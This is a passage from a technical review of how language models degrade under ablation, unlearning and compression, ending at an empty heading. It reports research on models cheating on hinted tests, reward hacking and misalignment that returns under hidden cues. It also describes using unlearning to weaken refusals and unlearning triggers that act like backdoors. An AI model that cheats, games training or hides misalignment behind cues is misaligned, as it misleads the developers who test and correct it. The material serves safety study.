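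The search disabled attention heads while a model retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich:

1. Disable each head alone, and rank the heads by how closely the reply then resembles the target type of speech.
2. Disable heads together, in that order, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50 percent.
3. Restore every head that the lesion can do without while staying above 50 percent.

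Across 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and the other 12 ended in scrambled output. On the seven models used to compare methods, it succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations, while methods guided by transcript statistics instead of the classifier succeeded in between 2 and 10 of the 42. The classifier's labels alone would be weak evidence because it both guided the search and judged the results, but human experts agreed with 90 percent of its labels on the lesioned models' answers.

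One lesion disabled 101 attention heads in Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta. The model had told the Cinderella story fluently, but after the lesion it produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although it still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story. Any reader would notice that failure. The Wernicke-like lesions, which the search found in 17 of 22 combinations, are more worrying for an operator because the text stays fluent, so a monitor that looks only for garbled or repetitive output would probably miss them.

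The lesions also impaired the models on tasks other than the story prompt. On a separate set of short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the lesioned models got a median of 4 out of 15 right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. On multiple-choice questions about history and global facts, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89, which means the probability dropped to about 41 percent of its earlier value. But lesions chosen to produce Broca-like or Wernicke-like speech on the story prompt did so in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts.

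Restoring a disabled head did not reliably help either. For most heads in a typical lesion (a median of 83 percent), restoring that head alone ended the aphasia-like speech. But the classifier labeled 80 percent of the resulting answers as scrambled and only 13 percent as normal. Restoring one head therefore often left the model further from normal speech than before, so operators cannot assume that partly reversing a change will bring a model closer to normal.

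### Cutting out one task

Targeted removal depends on finding components that serve only one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether such components exist. For each of six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, they identified a circuit, the set of components that contributes most to the answers. They then zeroed each circuit in five models and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

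When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. The circuits overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, all six tasks' circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. The main findings held when Li and Subramani replaced the removed components' outputs with their averages instead of zero.

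Removing smaller components had more task-specific effects. With circuits made of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered the score on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit did. But the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only about 4 percent of the neurons important to any single example. An engineer who deleted these recurring neurons could badly impair performance on the task without having found most of what the model uses to perform it.

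Addition was a partial exception. Removing the larger components that were in its circuit but not in the circuit of the task under comparison eliminated 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. Even this unusually selective removal would fail the requirement that losing one part leaves the others working as before. Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to safety methods that adjust directions in a model's internal activity instead of deleting whole components.

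### Redundancy and the few critical parts

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* summarizes earlier work showing that most attention heads can be removed with little loss of performance and that large models can work without many of their attention layers. This suggests that a model's performance declines gradually as components are removed.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Yu and colleagues found that disabling between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to make each of the 21 language models they tested collapse. They added noise to a short text, ranked neurons by how much their activity changed, and then set the top-ranked ones to zero until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and over 1.1 billion neurons, disabling three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to more than 22,000. Three models in this size class scored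 zero afterward on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of coding, mathematics and following instructions.

The collapse was sudden. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in a small Llama model:

| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | About 1.6 million |

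The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing all four neurons raised the model's perplexity far above that, while removing three raised it only somewhat above normal.

These results show that the common engineering shortcut of testing one fault at a time can miss serious failures. An engineer who deleted these neurons singly, in pairs or in threes would have seen a mild decline and no warning of what deleting more would do. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since a model with 1.1 billion neurons has about 600 million billion pairs. Random testing would not help much, because critical neurons are rare. When Qin and colleagues deleted up to 1,000 random neurons from their largest models, perplexity rose only gradually.

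Removing certain individual weights, called "super weights", has a similar effect. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed weights that an earlier study had located in five models, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and about 4,400 in the larger OLMo-7B, yet OLMo-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Picking the most likely of four answers is much easier than writing a sentence, so a team that relied on the multiple-choice score would have badly underestimated the damage.

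Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical parts, since Qin and colleagues found a critical set of 11 neurons in one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The two teams deleted different kinds of units, but the size of a weight is evidently a poor guide to whether removing it will damage the model.

A model can be both redundant and fragile. Experiments that remove many ordinary heads or random neurons show the effect of a typical loss, while Qin and colleagues looked for the worst one. Most of the critical neurons were in the first and last layers, in the part of the feed-forward block that compresses its result before adding it to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues suggest that these are bottlenecks, whereas the middle layers have alternative routes. A full collapse is at least hard for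 an operator to overlook.

### Self-repair

Spare capacity explains only some of this tolerance. After a component is removed, others may also contribute more than they did before, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, described the effect in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The researchers gave the model about 1,200 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the original answer.

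Two changes offset the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after the ablation. Together these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model. The model showed this self-repair even though its developers had not used dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. An earlier theory had attributed self-repair to dropout.

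*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Three attention heads play a large part in supplying the name. Removing all three reduces the correct name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

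Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the model is intact, since removing either one changes nothing. They therefore measure each component's effect before and after removing the main heads and look for an increase. Given a random known backup and a random other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94 percent of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so about 67 percent of the time.

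The backups also depended on which heads were removed. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads and caused similar damage, the method no longer picked out the same backups, so the amount of damage does not determine which components will compensate.

### The affine law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component that seems to compensate for a removed signal was already opposing that signal, and that the removal makes this opposition visible. Their account does not require the model to detect a loss and respond to it, as the term "self-repair" suggests it does.

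In one experiment, researchers gave four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in a single fact and asked whether each statement was true or false. In every model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then changed the core's signal by degrees, using a dose, λ (lambda), to describe its state. The dose is +1 when the signal is intact, 0 when the signal does not distinguish true from false, and −1 when the signal has the opposite statement's value.

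For a component later in the model, the contribution to the correct verdict, E, follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

A component supports the correct answer when E is positive and opposes it when E is negative. "Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core. The slope, γ (gamma), sets how strongly the component responds to the core's signal. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which reinforces the signal, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight.

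Take an invented counterweight with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5.

| State of the core's signal | λ | E |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Weakened | 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

The counterweight lowers the correct answer's score in the intact model but raises it when the core's signal is gone. Its two coefficients are the same in every row, although someone who saw only the first and third rows might think it had changed to compensate for the loss. If the core had directly contributed 2 points to the score, and contributions add up, removing it would lower the score by only 1.5 points, because the counterweight's contribution rises by 0.5.

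The law also explains why ablation methods give different results. The dose is λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the value that replaces the core's output, m is the midpoint between the core's outputs on the true and false statements, and Δ is the false output minus the true one. The neuron described earlier outputs 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 3 and Δ is −2. Replacing its output with the average of 3 gives a dose of 0, and replacing it with the 2 from the false statement gives −1. A researcher who sets the output to zero to delete the signal instead gets a dose of −3, which reverses the signal and pushes it three times as far in the wrong direction as the false statement does.

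Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line to three doses and checked it against two held-out intermediate doses. The typical error was within 9 percent of the component's range of response. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test on the sentence-completion task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

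The claim has several limits:

- The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond full reversal the response levels off, so the formula would give a wrong answer for the zeroed neuron in the example.
- The main evidence comes from one task, a verdict of true or false in a single word. Whether anything similar holds when a model writes at length is unknown.
- The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere.

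Ahmad and colleagues say that self-repair has a single explanation, but this evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Their account may still be compatible with that of Gong and colleagues. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing while the signal is intact and 0.5 once the signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup, even though its response to the signal had never changed.

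If the law extends to other tasks, some effects of removing a component would be easier to predict. Ahmad and colleagues could already estimate from the weights alone which components would respond most strongly, but not in which direction.

### When a behavior survives

A model can still pass its tests after a developer removes an important component. McGrath and colleagues specifically warn against concluding from such a result that the component was unimportant. In GPT-2, the three main attention heads contributed much of the model's preference for the right name, but the model still favored that name without them.

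The model may have lost its reserve, which the tests it has just passed do not measure. A car with two steering motors still steers after one fails, but it can no longer tolerate another failure. Likewise, GPT-2 without its main heads depends on backup heads that made little difference before. A later change that would once have been harmless, such as removing one of those backups, can now affect the answer.

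Removing a component also makes the developer's earlier measurements out of date, because they rank the importance of components in the intact model, and the first removal can change that ranking. The model becomes less predictable even if all its visible behavior stays the same. Developers can measure the remaining components again after each removal, which is laborious but feasible for a few hundred attention heads, though not for every combination of a billion neurons.

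If a behavior disappears after an ablation, the removed component did not necessarily produce it. The replacement value may have disrupted a later part of the model, or the component may be one of the general-purpose components that Li and Subramani found in every task's circuit. A developer who deletes a component to eliminate a dangerous ability therefore needs to check what other abilities the model has lost, and whether the dangerous one returns when the prompt changes.

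### Language and facts, but not goals or conduct

These experiments tested whether damaged models could tell stories, repeat words, complete sentences, judge facts and answer exam questions. Qin and colleagues also tested coding and instruction following, but only on models that had already collapsed. None of the studies measured how often damaged models refused harmful requests, gave them tools and a task with many steps, or examined whether they still pursued the same goals.

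The results do not transfer easily to those questions. A model reduced to repeating "the" cannot carry out a plan, so severe damage probably limits what an agent can do. Lighter damage is harder to judge, because an agent that still writes fluently and can still call its tools might have lost the ability to notice a mistake or the tendency to ask before deleting a file. Having it write a story about Cinderella would not reveal either loss. In Kadadekar's compressed Llama model, refusals disappeared while text quality held up, but compression changes nearly every weight slightly, whereas ablation removes a few parts completely. These studies did not test whether caution or competence fails first when components are missing.

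## Removing knowledge or behavior from a model

Developers who want a model to forget something dangerous usually use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behavior, without retraining it from scratch. Unlike a researcher doing ablation, who removes a known component to learn what it does, the developer knows what to remove but not where it is in the model. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what should go, and usually a retain set, with examples of what should stay. Further training then determines which weights change.

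### The model that never saw the data

The ideal result is a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, express the goal as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

M_unlearned(y | x) ≈ M_retrained(y | x)

Here M(y | x) is the probability that a model gives reply y to prompt x. The two models should agree on the forgotten material as well as on everything else. A model retrained without the Harry Potter books would still answer a question about them, probably with a guess or an admission of ignorance. A model that answers with gibberish falls short of the ideal, even though it reveals nothing.

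The ideal result of removing data from a model is the model that would exist if it had been trained without that data, and retraining from scratch produces this by definition. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that retraining is often impractical for a large language model, but that privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand the deletion of their data. Developers therefore fine-tune the existing model to approximate the retrained one. They usually cannot measure how close they came, because they have no retrained model for comparison.

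Researchers can measure how well a model has forgotten something in small artificial cases. The TOFU benchmark consists of biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some of them. They can build the ideal model for comparison just by repeating the fine-tuning without those authors.

Nobody has such a comparison for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a substitute, a set of questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons of mass destruction. A low score after unlearning counts as success, but a model can score low because it lacks the knowledge, declines to answer or is broken. Only a model that lacks the knowledge resembles the ideal of one that never learned it.

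The ideal of a model that never saw certain training examples fits behavior less well than facts. A tendency to refuse or to deceive may come from many parts of a model's training, so it is hard to say which examples should have been left out.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set:

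1. Take a prompt from the forget set and the reply that the model should forget.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives that reply.
3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this probability.
4. Repeat with the other examples.

Formally, the developer minimizes this quantity, called a loss:

L_GA = average of log π_θ(y | x) over the forget set

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives reply y to prompt x. The trouble is that a logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting a reply's probability from 50 percent to 5 percent lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 5 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the loss by another 2.3. Training can continue like this indefinitely, long after the reply has stopped appearing.

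Zhang and colleagues showed in a simple classifier that each unlearning step keeps changing the model at nearly full strength on examples it has already forgotten. On the TOFU benchmark, forgetting improved briefly and then worsened, while the model's general performance dropped to zero and it began writing gibberish. They call this "catastrophic collapse".

Adding a retain set makes collapse less likely. The loss then has two terms:

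L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and α sets its weight. Each step now lowers the probability of the replies in the forget set while keeping those in the retain set probable. The retain term directly protects only what the retain set contains, which is a small sample of what a large model knows. The effect on the model's other knowledge depends on how closely that knowledge is related to either set.

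### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected replies, which come from the forget set. Its loss is:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

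π_ref is the original model, so r is the probability of the unwanted reply as a fraction of what it was before unlearning. β is a positive number chosen by the developer. As r approaches zero the loss also approaches zero, so it has a floor that gradient ascent lacks.

Differentiating the loss gives the strength of each step, which is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times the step that gradient ascent would take. With β = 1, it changes as follows:

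| Probability of the unwanted reply, as a share of the original | Strength relative to gradient ascent |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 |
| 50 percent | 0.67 |
| 10 percent | 0.18 |
| 1 percent | 0.02 |

If β is close to zero, the strength stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simplified model that NPO at ordinary settings moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On the TOFU benchmark, NPO-based methods gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

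NPO can still damage knowledge outside the forget set, so developers usually add a retain term here too. On the retain set, they can use the ordinary prediction loss or penalize any difference between the new and original models' predictions. The second option trains the model to keep answering as before, including where it was wrong.

### Disrupting internal representations

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probability of a reply. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark, acts on the model's internal activity. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, training pushes this activity toward a random vector when the model reads forget text and keeps it near the original when the model reads retain text. The loss is:

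L_RMU = average of ‖z − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖z − z_ref‖² over the retain set

In this formula, z is the activity at a chosen layer and z_ref is the activity of an unchanged copy of the model at the same layer. Before training begins, the developer draws a random direction u and chooses a length c. The first term is small when forget text produces the meaningless signal c·u. Later layers then receive little useful information when the hazardous topic comes up. Unlike in gradient ascent, the retain set here preserves the activity inside the model and only indirectly the reply.

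RMU changes only a few layers, so it takes little compute. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU perturbs these layers without regard to which features they carry, although dangerous and harmless knowledge may overlap there. Fang and colleagues add that RMU's developers chose the layers by trial and error.

KUDA, Fang and colleagues' method, aims for a cleaner separation between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. It looks for feed-forward blocks that seem to store the knowledge to remove, then restricts weight changes to directions that retained inputs hardly use. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and retained text always produces (1, 0). Changing the weights that multiply the second number has no effect on the layer's output for retained text. In general, if x is any input the layer receives from retained text,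 W is the layer's weights and Δ is the change to them, then x·Δ = 0 guarantees that x·(W + Δ) = x·W.

If this held exactly for everything worth keeping, unlearning would meet the first condition for graceful degradation, that losing one part leaves the others working as before. Fang and colleagues had to relax the rule because the two kinds of knowledge are entangled. KUDA removed nearly all of the target knowledge by their measure, but it also reduced general performance by 1.7 percent on WMDP and 3.1 percent on another unlearning benchmark.

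It is doubtful that any of these methods erases knowledge. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that current methods hide it. They cite other researchers who recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning the model on unrelated tasks, quantizing it, or removing particular directions from its internal activity (a form of ablation).

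### Ordinary questions with a forgotten word

Much of the research on unlearning examines whether an attacker can recover the removed knowledge. Huu-Tien and colleagues studied users who aren't trying to recover it, and found that a single word from the forget set, appearing by chance in an ordinary question, can make an unlearned model misbehave. For example, a model made to forget hazardous virology might mishandle a history question that mentions a virus.

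They compare this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers plant backdoors deliberately, by training a model to link a harmless-looking phrase with a bad output. Unlearning similarly links words in the forget set with scrambled activity or another unnatural target, and the link takes effect wherever those words occur. A developer who tests the model only on questions without these words would miss the problem.

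Their theory also explains why the resulting errors are hard to predict. They assume that forgetting a word adds small random noise to the model's activity, which roughly matches what they observed. The change in the output then averages zero, with a spread that depends on how sensitive the model is at that point. A developer could in principle estimate how widely the answers will vary, but not in which direction a particular answer will move.

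The proposed remedy is to add small random noise to the model's activity on retain examples during unlearning, so that the model learns to answer correctly despite it. Huu-Tien and colleagues report that this made models considerably more robust without reducing forgetting or retained performance. The original loss functions use retain examples only to preserve what the model knew, but adding noise also trains it to tolerate disturbance.

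### Refusals that weaken together

The same methods can remove a behavior, including a safeguard. A company might have a legitimate reason to do this, since a chatbot for doctors has to answer medical questions that a general assistant should decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to weaken refusals in one domain at a time and then measured refusals in seven domains. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model refused.

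| Test domain | Original model | After weakening cybersecurity refusals | After weakening safety refusals | Safety refusals weakened, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 94 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 18 |
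| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

When the intervention targeted safety, a broad category of harmful requests, refusals fell by 57 percentage points in that domain and by the same amount on both the bias and cybersecurity tests, two domains it was supposed to leave alone. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 59.1 to 58.0.

That stability is partly a result of the method, because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions of the model whose scores on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3 percent. It would be sensible for a developer to do the same, but she could not then treat a good MMLU score as independent evidence that the change was narrow.

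Weakening refusals in cybersecurity had a more limited effect, lowering safety refusals by 30 points and bias refusals by only 2. A Qwen model of similar size showed the same contrast. Weakening its cybersecurity refusals reduced its safety refusals only from 98 to 91 percent, while weakening its safety refusals reduced cybersecurity refusals from 93 to 13 percent and bias refusals from 100 to 62 percent.

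The researchers added a retain set containing refusals from the other domains to limit the spillover. In the Mistral model, this fully restored refusals on cybersecurity but regained only 17 of the 57 points lost on bias. A comparison method, ordinary fine-tuning on compliant replies, recovered much better with similar retain data, reaching 96 percent on bias. But it also raised cybersecurity refusals to 99 percent, far above the original 67, so it did not preserve the model's original pattern of refusals in the other domains.

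Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that the spillover occurs because the domains' internal representations overlap. In the original Mistral model, they computed a direction in the activity of an early layer for each of the two target domains and compared it with the activity that prompts from the other domains produced. The safety direction overlapped with activity from all the other domains, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with activity from safety prompts. This matches the pattern of damage. Since researchers can measure the overlap before changing the model, it might help them predict the damage, but the evidence so far is a correlation in a handful of cases.

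The paper's title calls the spillover "emergent misalignment", a term for broad bad behavior that appears after a model is trained on something narrow. The measurements support a weaker claim, because they record how often the model refused, and a model that answers a question about religious stereotypes may answer it fairly. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after the safety intervention, with the Qwen model's rate falling from 51.5 to 10.5 percent, so some of the change was a drop in general reluctance to answer. Even so, an operator who expected to weaken one safeguard would have weakened several.

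### Searching for unexpected changes

Mushtaq and colleagues knew which seven domains to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method for changes that nobody has thought to look for:

1. Group a large collection of prompts by topic, and have the original and altered models answer the same prompts.
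2. Show another language model about 20 pairs of answers on one topic, and have it propose a difference between the two models in plain words.
3. Give this hypothesis to a language model acting as judge, along with new answers whose source is hidden, and have it score which model each answer matches.
4. Keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

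To check the method, the researchers gave a model 36 personas through hidden instructions, and the method recovered all of them. They then applied it to a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had made to forget Harry Potter. On prompts that ask a model to continue a text about a person or group, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed. These prompts were not chosen for a connection with Harry Potter. The altered model left blanks or repeated the prompt more often than the original. It also contradicted itself, assigned people the wrong roles and invented details.

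The effect was mild. Given one answer from each model, the judge ranked them correctly about 59 percent of the time on average and 64 percent at best, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed. The damage therefore seems concentrated in text about named people and things, roughly what the unlearning targeted.

Editing a few facts in a model can change much more than those facts. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by editing its weights. A conventional yes-or-no test of personality and values showed almost no change, but in longer answers the edited model drifted toward Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics, apparently because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

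The method can only find differences that its prompts bring out, and it may miss rare failures because it examines typical answers. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, compared the two models internally to try to avoid having to choose test questions. They ran both models on the same general text and trained a third network to describe their activity in terms of shared features, such as a response to religious language. They then measured whether each feature had become stronger or weaker. A language model labeled the features with subjects, and the researchers checked these labels against the subjects in which MMLU scores had fallen.

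For three models trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge, the method identified the affected subjects with 92 to 98 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for random choice. It was less accurate on emergent misalignment, for which the paper reports 68 percent in its results but 50 percent in its introduction. For ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, asking GPT-4o what might go wrong was slightly more accurate than the method, at 94 percent compared with 93 percent.

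Kassem and colleagues describe this as predicting side effects, but the comparison requires both models, so a developer cannot use it to predict side effects before she makes the change. She can use it to decide where to test next. The comparison also requires access to the models' internal activity, which customers of a commercial service don't have, and the researchers note that it finds correlations and cannot prove that a given intervention caused a given effect.

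### Misalignment behind a cue

These tools test for damage caused by removing something. Even if a developer removes bad behavior and finds no damage, the behavior may return in circumstances she never tested.

In the best-known example of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. Each one largely removed the bad behavior from standard tests in at least some settings, but cues that resembled the training still triggered some of it. The researchers call this remaining behavior conditional misalignment.

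One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of recipes. Twenty percent of the recipes, all for fish dishes, contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

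The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on mixtures containing up to 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary, non-programming questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time.

Another remedy, training the model on good examples afterward, worked better. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. A developer who asked the eight standard questions 100 times each would expect about three misaligned answers with the cue, and probably none or one without it.

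The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is used during the original training. The developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behavior look expected, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its general character, and leaves the instruction out after training. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from a small set of answers, all in a distinctive format, to identify itself as Hitler when asked for its name in that format. Without inoculation, it did so 31 percent of the time. When the training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the model almost never did so afterward unless given that instruction again, which brought the behavior back nearly every time. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring it back, though the rates varied widely between training runs.

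This last result makes the cues hard to guess. Someone who knew about the insecure code might think of testing the model with a Python template, but hardly anyone would expect an explicit prohibition to trigger the behavior it prohibits. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a practitioner would find the right cues without knowing what the bad training data contained, which most companies that build on somebody else's model do not know. Searching through all possible cues may also be impractical.

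The remedies still reduced the overall rate of bad behavior. The experiments used small amounts of supervised training, whereas companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens those that score well. Some features of that setting seem to help. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own replies instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the exact training instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent, and disappeared under similar instructions. Including the reasoning behind each reply reduced the rate in another model from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

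Dubiński and colleagues also cite evidence from a more realistic setting, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training eliminated the resulting misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, so an ordinary change of task served as the cue.

### Suppression that survives further training

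He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They judged methods by whether the bad behavior stopped, whether it stayed away after more training, and whether the model kept its general abilities.

Experiments on the PEARL training method started with two models that had been trained to misbehave. One cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed endorsement of a wrong answer. The other was trained on insecure code and gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions. PEARL is based on earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that gets past them may keep misbehaving. The method collects bad replies from the misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there.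 Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that recover, as well as good replies written from the beginning.

The table compares PEARL with two standard methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The figures show how often a hint changed the cheating model's correct answer to the suggested wrong one, and what share of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned.

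| Method | Cheating, after suppression | Cheating, after retraining on 2,000 bad examples | Misaligned answers, after suppression | Misaligned answers, after retraining on 18,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Before suppression, the rates were 70.3 percent for cheating and 29.5 percent for misaligned answers. Retraining on the original bad examples is a severe test, but PEARL's 21.8 percent cheating rate afterward was still below the 26.1 percent rate at which GPT-OSS-20B followed the hints before it was taught to cheat. After more ordinary further training, on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning, PEARL's cheating rate rose only to 4.1 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for fine-tuning.

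On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, plain fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples, probably because the developers could use it to target a known hint directly. The insecure-code model's misaligned answers did not return after unrelated training under any of the methods tested, so PEARL had no real advantage there.

He and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which gave Qwen3-4B the lowest cheating rate of all, 0.6 percent. But the model also gave the right answer to only 0.7 percent of the questions with hints. It rarely cheated because it had largely stopped answering properly. A developer who measured only cheating would have recorded this as the best result in the study.

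These findings partly address the concern about conditional misalignment. When developers know the cue, as they did with the cheating model, they can train against it and then test with the cue present to confirm that the behavior is nearly gone. The insecure-code model is a harder case. To test it, He and colleagues used the eight standard questions and 48 others and checked the scores with several independent judges, but they did not put the questions into the code-like format that revealed hidden misalignment in the work of Dubiński and colleagues.

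PEARL withstood retraining that undid shallower suppression, which suggests that it changes more than the surface of the model's behavior. Some cue could still bring out the misbehavior, however. PEARL teaches recovery only from the kinds of misbehavior that one model produced and an automated judge recognized, and these may not have included responses that appear only with a Python template.

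## Reducing a model's numerical precision or size

Developers compress a model to make it smaller without removing any of its abilities, whereas unlearning is meant to remove one. A model with seven billion weights needs 14 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for a laptop. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) describes such compression as standard practice on phones, on other small devices and in cloud services with limited resources. Compression also lowers a cloud operator's cost per answer and lets the same chips serve more people when demand is high.

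Reducing a model's precision or size gives users a different model from the one the developer tested. Any change in its functions puts it in a degraded mode, even though nobody intended to disable anything. Kaya notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, that third parties often make these copies with a single command, and that people usually check only the copies' capability.

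### Quantization and pruning

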